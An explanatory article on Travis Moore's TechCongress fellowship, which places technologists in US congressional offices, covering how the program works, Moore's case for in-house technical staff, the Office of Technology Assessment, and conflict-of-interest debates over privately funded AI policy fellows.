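# Travis Moore and TechCongress: building technical and AI expertise inside the US Congress

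## Travis Moore, TechCongress and how a congressional fellowship works

Travis Moore is the founder and executive director of TechCongress, a US nonprofit that places engineers, computer scientists, data scientists and similar specialists, whom it calls technologists, in congressional offices for about a year. They advise lawmakers on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, data privacy and other technical subjects. TechCongress, not Congress, pays them. Moore thinks Congress can't legislate well on technology, including AI, until it has its own technical staff.

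Moore isn't a technologist. His degrees are in marketing and contemporary European politics, according to *Travis Moore*, a profile from New America, the Washington think tank that first housed TechCongress. He spent six years on the staff of Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was later its senior Democrat. For Waxman's last two years in office, 2013 and 2014, Moore was legislative director, the aide who runs a member's policy work. His subjects included technology, health care and the environment.

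TechCongress credits Moore with starting a digital communications training program in Congress, a conference for more than 150 senior Democratic staff, and Legisletters, a platform that collects the policy letters members of Congress send. He later co-founded #CongressToo, a group of 1,500 former staffers that brought the #MeToo movement to Capitol Hill and led a push for reforms that became law in late 2018.

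### The 2013 cybersecurity vote

In 2013 the House was about to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill to let companies and federal agencies exchange information about cyber threats. Much of the fight over it was about what would happen to ordinary people's data. Moore had to recommend how Waxman should vote. In *Travis Moore's Written Testimony before Congress*, Moore (2021) called it a tough vote for Waxman.

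He couldn't work out what counted as personally identifiable information, or what it would mean for the Department of Homeland Security or a private company to anonymize data. Deleting the names from a set of records often isn't enough, because someone can match what remains, such as a birth date or a postal code, against another set of records and identify the people. A clause requiring companies to anonymize data could therefore protect a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what "anonymize" means, and an aide who can't tell which would struggle to advise on the vote.

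Moore looked for someone on the congressional staff with the expertise to help him work through this and found nobody, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist. The lobbyist's answers may have been good (Moore doesn't say what they were), but he had no colleague who could check them.

This is Moore's own account, given eight years after the event, and he has told the origin story in other ways. When the fellowship launched in October 2015, Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* dated his realization to when National Security Agency surveillance became a top issue in Congress. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), he describes himself as "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up". The versions are broadly compatible, but they suggest a series of such moments rather than one decisive vote.

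### What congressional staff do, and what a fellow is

Most congressional aides who work on policy serve either one member or one committee. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003), a fact sheet from Congress's research service, lists the work of a member's personal staff as developing legislation, running the office, dealing with the press, answering mail, scheduling, and casework, which means helping constituents who have problems with government agencies. Committee staff organize hearings, write reports and prepare markups, the meetings at which a committee amends a bill line by line. They also help members during floor debate and in the negotiations that reconcile House and Senate versions of a bill.

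In a personal office, the policy work typically falls to a few legislative assistants under a legislative director. Each assistant handles a portfolio of subjects, which involves reading the bills, meeting the people who want something from them, writing memos and recommending votes. Portfolios can be very wide. *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress' list of placements for 2026, shows one fellow in Representative Matt Van Epps' office covering space and technology, cybersecurity, energy, natural resources, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Committee aides usually cover fewer subjects in more depth. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cautions that these arrangements vary because members have broad discretion over how they run their offices.

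A fellow works temporarily on such a team but is paid by an outside source. Under the House Ethics Committee's manual, an office may accept a fellow's temporary services while the fellow's employer keeps paying them. An organization with no ties to the office should run the program and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. House members and staff may not raise or disburse money for a program that places fellows in their own offices. Fellows with outside pay are not House employees, but the committee recommends that offices hold them to all House rules.

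Congressional fellowships existed before TechCongress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programs from sponsors as varied as the American Chemical Society and the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry. Moore took his model from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year, and applied it to technology.

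### From application to placement

The Congressional Innovation Fellowship, TechCongress's main program, has an early-career track for people with two to six years of experience and a mid-career track for people with eight or more. Applicants with seven can apply to both. Years in graduate school count as experience. According to TechCongress's *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants must be US citizens or eligible for DACA, the program for people who came to the country illegally as children, and they must move to Washington because the work is in person. They must also understand how technology works and be able to explain it to people who don't, but they don't need a computer science degree or government experience.

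TechCongress has broadened its definition of a technologist over the years. Early on, it looked for science and engineering degrees or equivalent experience, according to Khan's (2026) *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. It has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. For 2027 it also hoped to find one or two fellows in climate and energy, government innovation, or the way the government funds and conducts science. Khan writes that offices were eager for such people. The word "technologist" is now less precise than it was in 2016, which matters a little when counting technologists.

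Applicants write a technology policy memo and two essays, one on their qualifications and one on their motives. They may use AI to write these. Khan reasons that a ban wouldn't stop anyone, and that reviewers notice when a language model has written the personal answers. Applicants also remove their names from their résumés, because a technical panel scores the written applications without knowing whose they are. TechCongress' *Selection Timeline* lists the remaining steps as a 20-minute interview, a 45-minute interview, reference checks and offers. The organization aimed to settle the January 2027 group by mid-November 2026.

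Admission is competitive, and Moore told Bannan (2021), in *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, that a typical cycle drew 200 to 300 applications. He said he selected for four things: technical ability, skill at explaining technology in plain language, teamwork, and a vision of how the year would change the applicant's career.

Fellows arrive in January and spend three weeks in orientation. TechCongress (2026) describes this year's program. In the first week, fellows studied the structure of Congress, committee jurisdictions and how a bill becomes law. In the second, they practiced writing the documents staffers rely on, mainly memos and letters, and learned to plan a hearing. Former fellows described their work on two legislative efforts, one on algorithmic accountability and one on national data privacy. Orientation ended on January 29 with an event where the fellows met staff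 from offices that might take them on.

Fellows then match with an office, and they do much of the choosing. TechCongress sets up meetings and interviews and gives advice, but it doesn't assign anyone. Both the fellow and the office have to agree to the placement. Matching officially takes three weeks, though in 2026 it ran through February and March. TechCongress says no fellow has ever failed to find a place, but cautions that committees whose work requires security clearances may be reluctant to host one. Placements can differ from what fellows expected. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, told Roll Call that she ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

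TechCongress aims to place equal numbers of fellows with each party. For 2026 it set out to recruit up to 20 fellows, ten for Democratic offices and ten for Republican ones. Sixteen arrived, and the placement list has 15 names, with eight fellows working for Democrats, six for Republicans and one at the House Appropriations Committee with no party given. Ten of the 15 are in personal offices and five are with committees. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* for 2025 shows seven fellows with each party.

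### The year itself

A fellow reports to a senior aide, such as a legislative director or a committee's staff director, and does much the same work as permanent staff. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists researching policy, briefing members and their aides, writing legislation, preparing hearings and investigations, and building coalitions with outside groups. Nine of the 15 fellows placed in 2026 have AI in their portfolios. One works on AI and energy for Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, and another on AI governance and online safety for Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat.

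Most fellows advise on policy and don't build or fix anything. One exception is a fellow with Senator Mark Warner, who is helping to develop AI-assisted ways for staff to research and track information. TechCongress is fairly modest about what a fellow can achieve in a year. It tells applicants that it is "honestly rare" for a fellow to get a bill passed, and it defines success mostly by what the fellow learns. That is sensible guidance, but it doesn't fit well with the claims of large impact in the organization's publicity.

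Mid-career fellows starting in January 2027 will serve until December, and early-career fellows until October, each with the option of a short extension. The TechCongress (2026) job posting lists stipends of $100,600 a year for mid-career fellows and $6,500 a month for early-career fellows, or $65,000 over ten months. The 2026 rates were $96,750 a year for mid-career fellows and the equivalent of $73,500 a year for early-career fellows. TechCongress also provides up to $425 a month toward health insurance, up to $2,000 each for relocation, the first month's housing and official travel, and $500 for professional clothes.

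### From two fellows to a national model

Moore launched the program on October 1, 2015, at New America's Open Technology Institute, with seed money from the investor Reid Hoffman. It was to have three fellows, each paid $52,500 for nine months. More than 200 people applied in three weeks, and New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) introduced two: JC Cannon, who had spent 16 years at Microsoft, and John Costello, an analyst of Chinese defense and security. Cannon worked on the privacy of electronic health records for the Democrats on a House health subcommittee, and Costello worked on cybersecurity for the Republicans on a House information technology subcommittee, according to TechCongress' *Meet the 2016 Congressional Innovation fellows*.

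The 2019 class of eight was the largest until then, according to FedScoop's *New TechCongress fellows come from industry, defense and government tech roles*. During the pandemic, TechCongress tripled the Congressional Innovation Scholars, then a separate early-career program. It also added the one-time Congressional Digital Service Fellowship to help Congress work remotely. In 2021 TechCongress left New America and became an independent organization.

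Annual classes have stayed small since then. TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and 15 in 2026, nearly double the 2019 class but short of the 20 it was hoping for this year.

Published totals differ slightly. In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gave 130 fellows placed on Capitol Hill. Roll Call reported 140 in February 2026, and Khan wrote in June of "nearly 140" technologists placed in Congress since 2015. TechCongress' job posting *Vice President of Expansion* (2026), from the end of June, gave "more than 146 fellows". In August, *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, gave 146 technologists sent into Congress. Adding the 16 fellows who arrived in January to December's 130 makes 146, so the higher figure probably counts everyone who started this year, including the one missing from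 the placement list. None of the sources explains the lower figure of about 140. The difference is too small to affect any argument about the program, and its size can fairly be given as about 140 to 146 fellows.

TechCongress is now trying to grow outside Washington. In 2025 it placed its first fellow in a state legislature, as TechCongress' *Supporting State Legislature Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPFs)* describes. The fellow, Dean Alderucci, is a former congressional fellow who advises Connecticut's legislature. In October 2025 TechCongress co-hosted a forum for people running or planning state fellowships. TechCongress (2026) lists 14 states represented there, and participants worried most about fundraising.

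Under the plan for the states, unlike the one for Congress, local organizations such as universities and nonprofits would run the fellowships. TechCongress would supply templates, train program directors in a 12-month course and cover up to half the costs in the launch years. The first pilots are in Michigan, Colorado, Pennsylvania and California. TechCongress also plans fellowships for state attorneys general and, in the longer term, for legislatures abroad.

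Moore has spent the fall of 2026 as a visiting fellow at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, in a program whose fellows host events and lead small discussion groups with students. His theme is "Who Staffs Tech Policy?"

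## Moore's argument that Congress needs technologists on its own staff

Moore argues that technology is part of every subject Congress deals with, but almost nobody on its staff has training in it. In his view, aides who need help therefore go to companies with a stake in the answer. He concludes that Congress should have its own experts, and told Roll Call in February 2026 that the expertise "needs to live in-house".

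Of these, only the shortage of trained staff can be counted, and Moore has counted it roughly. The rest is based on experience and judgment. In his 2021 testimony, Moore said that every issue before Congress is a tech issue. That's an exaggeration, but the subject is spread widely. Encryption might go to one committee and cybersecurity to another, while an aide who covers health care has to deal with electronic medical records. A few experts on one committee wouldn't reach all the staff who handle these issues.

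The evidence that aides turn to interested companies is mostly Moore's own call to a lobbyist before the 2013 cybersecurity vote. He doesn't mention trying the Congressional Research Service, which might have helped. Berin Szóka, founder of the think tank TechFreedom, offers some support in Cato Unbound's *Congress’s Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, a 2019 debate among four policy specialists. After eleven years of working with congressional staffers, he described them as overworked and taking expertise wherever they could find it. He thought this was a more obvious cause of undue corporate influence than corporate money. His account is also one person's experience, and he is one of the outsiders who advise staffers.

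It's also unclear how much bad technology law comes from ignorance. Hutton's *Why Congress can't handle the coming decade of tech problems* cites Senator Lindsey Graham's Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act as a bill whose sponsor didn't understand the technology. The bill would have helped police get into encrypted devices, and critics said it would let criminals and foreign agencies in too. But Graham may have understood that risk and thought it worth taking. A technologist on staff could have explained the risk, but couldn't have settled whether catching criminals justified it.

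### Counting the technologists

In 2021, Moore told the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress that he estimated fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff, or under 0.6%, had backgrounds and training in technology. According to Hutton, Moore had found only seven such people during his years in Waxman's office. Other press reports have put the number at six or seven, sometimes out of 15,000.

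The 3,500 figure covers legislative staff, who work on policy, while the 15,000 figure must also include schedulers, press secretaries, caseworkers and others who aren't expected to advise on a cybersecurity bill. Hutton puts the staff of House personal and committee offices alone at 7,200 to 7,900 in 2015. For an argument about who advises members on legislation, 3,500 is the better denominator, and using 15,000 makes the shortage look about four times worse.

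Hutton also says the 20 technologists in 2021 made up around 0.2% of the workforce, but that would require a workforce of about 10,000. Seven out of 3,500 is also 0.2%, so the article may have paired the old percentage with the new count.

The number of technologists is less certain than the total number of legislative staff. It is Moore's estimate rather than a survey result, and "backgrounds and training in technology" could mean a computer science degree or a few years at a software company. The rise from seven to 20 might reflect new hiring, a better search or a looser definition. But even if Moore had missed four out of every five technologists, they would still make up less than 3% of legislative staff, so his main point would hold.

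In 2021, TechCongress had 16 fellows and hoped to reach 24 within two years. According to Hutton, Moore believed that 24 would help ensure that a technologist read every piece of technology policy. Such a small number is hard to reconcile with the claim that every issue is a tech issue. Two dozen people might manage the bills on encryption and facial recognition, but they couldn't read everything that 535 members of Congress work on.

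### Who covers AI in the House

Irwin reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (October 2026) that no House member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to hire one for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He said every other office has someone who handles AI alongside several other subjects. Irwin calls the new job a fellowship and doesn't say who will pay for it. If an outside organization pays, Moran will have more expertise, but Congress still won't be funding its own.

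This finding is narrower than Moore's. It covers only House members' personal offices, not committees or the Senate, and it concerns job descriptions rather than training. It would therefore leave out a computer scientist who covers both AI and energy but count a political science graduate who covers only AI.

Members without specialists in their personal offices still get technical advice. According to Irwin, it usually comes from committee staff, who prepare briefings that personal aides adapt to their member's priorities. But the majority party hires most committee staff, and Moran sits on none of the committees that handle the main AI bills. A technical aide in the personal office is probably more useful to a member who, like Moran, is not on those committees, or who is in the minority.

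Moran has worked on AI legislation without such an aide. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another that would require them to keep the ability to shut down their models. Moore claims that Congress won't write AI bills well without technical staff, which is much harder to test than whether a member can write them at all.

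Moore told Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, that it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on crypto. This fits his view that technology is everywhere, since an office with one technologist needs someone who can move between subjects. He was still arguing for technical expertise in general when he spoke to Roll Call in 2026.

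### Why there are so few

Moore attributes much of the shortage of technologists to how people get jobs in Congress. He told the committee that his father, who had worked in the Senate, "opened my first door", which was an internship with Waxman in 2004. Many others start on campaigns. Newcomers then have to get by on an unpaid internship or a salary of about $28,000. An engineer with ten years' experience and no political contacts has no obvious place to start.

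Moore told Bordelon that there was "still a resource crunch" and that tightening staff budgets had aggravated the shortage. House personal and committee offices had 9,000 to 9,500 staff in 1979, well above the number in 2015. Hutton notes that a full-time staff assistant typically earned $24,000 to $45,000, while a software engineer at the security company Symantec earned $80,000 to $113,000. The comparison is a bit unfair because staff assistant is a junior job, but it gives a rough idea of the pay gap.

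Moore says there is no shortage of technologists willing to work in Congress. He told the committee that 865 had applied to TechCongress's programs in the previous year, some of them ready to take six-figure pay cuts. They were applying for a fellowship with a stipend, training and an end date, so the number is good evidence that many technologists would spend a year in Congress, but weaker evidence that they would build careers there on ordinary congressional pay.

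The evidence of demand has a similar weakness. Moore said the average fellow in 2019 received offers from eight offices, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech*, and several senators personally pitched their offices to fellows. Offices clearly wanted fellows, but they don't pay fellows' salaries, so the offers don't show how many offices would have paid for a technologist out of their own budgets.

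Szóka objected in the Cato Unbound debate that technology is only a small part of the problem, because Congress lacks experienced staff in general. In each chamber, fewer than ten subcommittee staff oversaw the Federal Communications Commission, which had 1,454 employees, and they had other agencies to watch too. Szóka would pay much higher salaries to keep experienced aides, whatever their subject. Moore sees technology as a special case. He told Bordelon that some sectors, such as health care, were "decently represented" on the staff but that technology wasn't.

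Both may be right, but better hiring routes alone won't fix turnover. A 2019 study cited by the Modernization Committee found that House staff in members' offices had been in their positions for an average of 2.5 years. A technologist hired on the same terms would probably leave about as quickly.

### What Moore asked for in 2021, and what the House did

Moore told the committee that fellowships let experienced people enter Congress laterally. He wanted Congress to expand two fellowships it already funded. The Technology and National Security Fellowship, modeled on TechCongress, brings recent science and engineering graduates to the Defense Department and Congress, and the Wounded Warrior program brings in veterans. He suggested that other committees, such as Energy and Commerce, set up similar programs with the agencies they oversee. He also wanted to make it easier for federal employees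 to spend time in Congress.

Moore asked that fellows already in Congress be trained in congressional procedure and given access to the courses that regular staff take, and that the aides who manage them get a guide. He also said offices should be able to sponsor fellows' security clearances and lend them a laptop and phone.

Many of Moore's other proposals concerned ordinary hiring. He wanted Congress to ban or discourage job advertisements that don't name the member who is hiring. The day before the hearing, he had seen one on the House job board that said only that a "senior Democrat" wanted an energetic, organized staffer, according to the transcript, *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience* (House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, 2022). People on TechCongress's Slack had posted a dozen messages trying to work out which member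 was looking for a tech aide. Moore also wanted Congress to put every opening on one central job board and buy software to help offices sort applications. He proposed surveying current staff about how they got their first job in Congress and what it paid.

The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress passed 20 recommendations by voice vote that July. Some of them, listed in its report *Recommendations to Increase Staff Capacity, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021), closely match Moore's requests. One was to give offices hiring software, though House administrators were already looking into this because chiefs of staff wanted it. Another was to let fellows have the same phones and laptops as professional staff. House rules had allowed fellows only equipment that an office had already bought and another staffer had used.

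The committee also recommended an office or coordinator to support interns and fellows. Moore had asked for much of the training but not for the office. Carlos Vera, of the group Pay Our Interns, proposed an intern support office at the same hearing. Issue One, a political reform group, had asked House appropriators for one covering both interns and fellows. None of the committee's 20 recommendations dealt with anonymous advertisements, a central job board, security clearances or the expansion of Congress's own fellowships.

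The House then created an Intern Resource Office, and the Committee on House Administration marked the recommendation as implemented in *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*. But the new office handles interns, not fellows. The committee reasoned that fellows are more experienced, that their host offices arrange suitable training with them, and that they typically don't take part in professional development programs. Moore had wanted Congress to open such programs to fellows.

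The committee did introduce new rules for fellows. An office must now file an agreement before a fellow can get a House ID or network account, and a fellow may serve no more than 12 months in any five years. The equipment problem seems to have persisted too, since *119th House Rules Recommendations*, a set of proposals for the Congress that began in January 2025, still included a proposal to clarify what equipment fellows could use.

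### The Office of Technology Assessment

The main alternative to a technologist in each office is one agency that serves every office. Congress created such an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. It had about 120 employees when it closed, and it relied heavily on outside experts. Congress controlled it closely, as Kevin Kosar, a researcher who studies Congress, explained in the Cato Unbound debate. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, appointed the director. The OTA could begin a study only at the request of a committee, the board or the director. It set out the advantages and disadvantages of different policies but didn't recommend one. According to Hutton, it produced more than 750 studies, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate change.

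Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995, after Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Lawmakers wanted to show the public that they could cut their own budget, and they also cut committee staff and a quarter of the workforce at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs. Some Republicans thought the OTA was wasteful, duplicative and biased against them. William Rinehart, another participant in the debate, also blamed the OTA's caution, arguing that it had made few enemies by staying out of controversies but had also failed to build a constituency to defend it.

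Moore told Bordelon that the OTA's closure was a major cause of today's shortage. Betsy Wright Hawkings, who spent most of 25 years in Congress as a chief of staff, however, wrote in the Cato Unbound debate that the OTA did little for members' offices and that most ordinary members didn't know it existed. Her experience is relevant because Moore thinks those offices lack that help. But she also faulted the OTA for the House's primitive e-mail system, while conceding that the system wasn't its job.

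GAO now does some of the OTA's work. It has its own technology assessment program, and in 2018 Congress directed it to hire more people for science and technology studies. The Congressional Research Service has filled some of the gap too. Four House Democrats who favor a revived OTA thought this wasn't enough and asked a House subcommittee to examine the gaps in GAO's support (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Reps. Takano, Casten, Foster, Beyer Emphasize Need for Broader Technical Competence*, 2023).

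Moore's trouble with the 2013 bill shows that an agency and an aide do different jobs. A good study of anonymization could have helped every office, but Moore couldn't have ordered one while working in a personal office, and he needed to know what the wording of one bill would do. A technical aide could have read the text with him and questioned the lobbyist's answers. But that aide would have worked for one member of one party, and the knowledge would have been lost when the aide left. A published study remains available, and people on both sides can argue from the same facts.

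The latest proposal would bring the two models closer together. In late October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which is fast for an agency but often too slow for an aide with a vote coming up. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could serve there for up to a year, much as fellows do.

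The bill's prospects aren't good. Takano introduced it with about two months left in the session, and it names no funding. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) had asked for $6 million to begin rebuilding the OTA in fiscal 2026. They wrote that an earlier attempt had passed in committee by voice vote but didn't make it into the final spending law.

Congress could both hire more policy staff and restore the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Modernization Committee had already recommended both, according to a list from the Levin Center (2024). Rinehart would start with the staff and treat the OTA as a last resort. *Should Congress Revive the Office of Technology Assessment?*, published by the American Action Forum, his employer at the time, suggested extending TechCongress's fellowship to more offices. Moore's 2021 proposals to the committee were about people and hiring and didn't include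 restoring the OTA.

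## The objection to privately funded fellows, and Moore's answer

Whoever pays a congressional fellow could gain some influence over the laws the fellow works on. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, therefore thinks fellows should stay away from policies their funders have an interest in. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him as saying that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress" and that these staffers could end up writing the industry's rules.

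A fellow might favor a funder's view without noticing, so the objection applies even if nobody has behaved badly. The office would struggle to detect the bias. Moore says offices need fellows because nobody else there understands the technology, but that also means nobody else there can easily check the fellow's advice.

### Horizon and the AAAS fellows

Politico published two investigations of AI fellowships in 2023. The first, in October, covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's early money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife finance. Moskovitz has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to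 the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

Critics feared these fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. Fortune (2023) described the affair as a reminder of how vulnerable the government is to special interests, but also noted record lobbying by big tech companies.

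A funder can steer a program without instructing anyone, by picking people who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy had earlier run a technology fellowship and listed an AI fellow serving with a Senate subcommittee on space and science. Applicants had to explain how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals, according to *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. It told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have varied politics, and that the host organization decides what a fellow works on.

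Some Horizon fellows have worked on subjects that matter to effective altruists. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported export controls on advanced chips, as many effective altruists do. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give US customers priority over foreign buyers for such chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. National security hawks also want export controls, so Banks could easily have reached the same position without a fellow. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

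Politico's second investigation, Bordelon's December 2023 report, was about six AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for the fellowships. Five of the fellows went to Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, and the sixth went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Some of the fellows had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google.

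Stretton's objection fits this program better than it fits Horizon. Open Philanthropy had strong views about AI, but these five companies stood to gain or lose money from the laws the fellows might work on. In AAAS's favor, most of the funding came from elsewhere, and the companies paid AAAS rather than the individual fellows.

### What the House and Senate require

House rules forbid private supplements, in cash or in kind, to a member's office budget, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees*. A skilled worker paid by someone else looks a lot like such a supplement, but the committee lets offices accept fellows from programs that are primarily of educational benefit to the fellow.

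The Senate applies a similar test. Under guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a program is mainly educational or mainly a way of getting the office's work done. TechCongress defines a successful year by what the fellow learns, which supports calling the program educational, but Moore weakens that case when he argues that Congress needs fellows because it is short of technologists.

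Both chambers also restrict work related to a sponsor's interests. The Senate's rule, quoted in POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, covers issues related to the interests of the company or industry that provides the funding. Read literally, it would have kept an AAAS fellow from working on AI policy if OpenAI was paying part of the stipend. POGO complains that Congress doesn't enforce such rules.

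Disclosure is stricter in the Senate. A rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report anyone who works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay. They give the amount and source of the pay in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which offices file when the fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves. The House had no similar rule when POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* compared the two chambers.

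Even the Senate form may not show who funds the sponsoring organization. It has a space for the organization's name, so a supervisor could presumably write "AAAS" and leave out OpenAI, or write "TechCongress" and leave out the foundations that fund it.

In his 2021 testimony, Moore proposed that the House keep a public register of every fellow paid from outside, whether by government or the private sector. It would show where the fellow worked, the amount of funding, its original source and any organization that had passed it along. Fellowship sponsors would also have to register every year. House offices now file an agreement for each fellow, which gives administrators a record but does not provide a public list of original funders.

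He also wanted former fellows to follow the same ethics rules as former staff, including a one-year ban on lobbying the office where they had served. The ban would have applied to TechCongress's own alumni. TechCongress says about a third of them return to industry in more policy-oriented roles. The limit is fairly weak, since a former fellow could still lobby other congressional offices.

### TechCongress's rules and its funders

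Moore answers the conflict-of-interest objection mainly with rules stricter than those of Congress. TechCongress says it takes no money from tech companies or other corporations and that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget. Funders have no influence over which fellows it chooses, how it trains them or where they work. TechCongress doesn't advocate on policy, and it avoids applicants with narrow interests or agendas.

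Fellows must also sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. TechCongress defines conflicts to include past, present and future work, board seats and the financial interests of a partner or dependent. This matters because a former or future employer may have more influence over a fellow than a foundation does. JC Cannon, for instance, came from Microsoft.

The ban on corporate money seems to hold, at least for cash. On its *Our Team* page, TechCongress thanks Quorum, a legislative software company, for free use of its platform and the law firm Wiley Rein for free legal help. But the ban doesn't cover people who made their fortunes in tech, such as Moskovitz and Reid Hoffman. Hoffman, who provided seed money in 2015, co-founded LinkedIn, was one of OpenAI's first donors and joined Microsoft's board in 2017.

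Moore had little money before the larger donors arrived. He raised about $8,000 through crowdfunding, according to *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by the Siegel Family Endowment, one of his funders. A Washington Post profile of the effort then helped him reach foundations such as Ford.

Since then, much of the known money has come from large foundations. In *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* (2018), the Knight Foundation announced $1 million to expand the program from six fellows to 16. In June 2022, TechCongress announced another $2.5 million from Knight. The Ford Foundation has made two large grants. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* record smaller ones.

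| Funder | Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Foundation | November 2018 | $1,000,000 | Expansion planned by 2020 |
| Ford Foundation | August 2019, increased April 2020 | $1,050,000 | July 2019 to June 2021 |
| Hewlett Foundation | October 2021 | $250,000 | 24 months |
| Hewlett Foundation | May 2022 | $200,000 | 12 months |
| Knight, as announced by TechCongress | June 2022 | $2,500,000 | Goals run to 2026 |
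| Packard Foundation | 2023 | $450,000 | 36 months |
| Ford Foundation | November 2023 | $615,000 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
| Hewlett Foundation | September 2024 | $250,000 | 24 months |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $450,000 | 40 months |

The 20% cap is harder to check because it depends on what "budget" means and how to count a grant that spans more than one calendar year. ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation*, a summary of the tax filings, shows that revenue grew from $3.2 million in 2022 to $4.6 million in 2024, while spending grew from $2.4 million to $2.9 million. Ford's $615,000 equals 21% of 2024 spending but only 13% of revenue. Three of the grant's twelve months fell in 2023, and excluding them lowers Ford's share of 2024 spending to about 16%.

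It is less clear whether Knight's grant stayed under the cap. If TechCongress spread the $2.5 million evenly over four years, Knight provided the equivalent of about 25% of its spending in 2023, or 17% of its revenue. (If the whole grant were counted in 2022, it would be 77% of that year's revenue.) So, with the grant spread evenly, Knight was under the cap if "budget" means revenue, but probably not if it means spending, which is the more natural reading. The Packard and Hewlett grants are well below the cap either way.

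There is also weak evidence of a larger breach. Impala's *TECHCONGRESS FOUNDATION*, from a company that compiles data on nonprofits, lists the largest grant TechCongress received in 2024 as more than $1.3 million. That would be at least 28% of the year's revenue and 45% of its spending. Impala doesn't name the funder. The grant could still comply if it was meant to last several years. TechCongress could resolve the question by publishing each funder's share of its budget every year.

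Another grant shows why Moore wanted to trace money to its original source. Cause IQ's *Techcongress Foundation*, also compiled from tax filings, lists $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that passes on gifts from wealthy donors, many of them in tech. Horizon has received millions of dollars through the same charity. The listing doesn't identify who funded the TechCongress grant, so an outsider can't tell how either funding rule applies to it.

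On the whole, TechCongress still looks less exposed to funder pressure than the AAAS program did. Its known foundation funders don't sell AI, and it ended 2024 with $6.2 million in net assets, enough for about two years of spending, so it could probably withstand losing a funder. The foundations do have preferences, but those attached to Knight's 2022 grant concerned how many people to recruit, their backgrounds and their political diversity rather than the advice they should give.

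InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, objects instead that a former Democratic aide runs this nonpartisan program and that left-of-center organizations supported it early on. The program places equal numbers of fellows with each party, which partly answers the objection because Republican offices can choose their fellows and decide what work to give them.

### Generalists, AI specialists and the verticals

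Moore's preference for generalists over applicants who want to work only on AI is also partly a safeguard, since TechCongress's rules link narrow interests with policy agendas. An applicant who will work only on AI may already have decided what Congress should do about it. But that person may also know far more about AI than a generalist, and some questions, such as whether a developer's safety tests are any good, require that knowledge.

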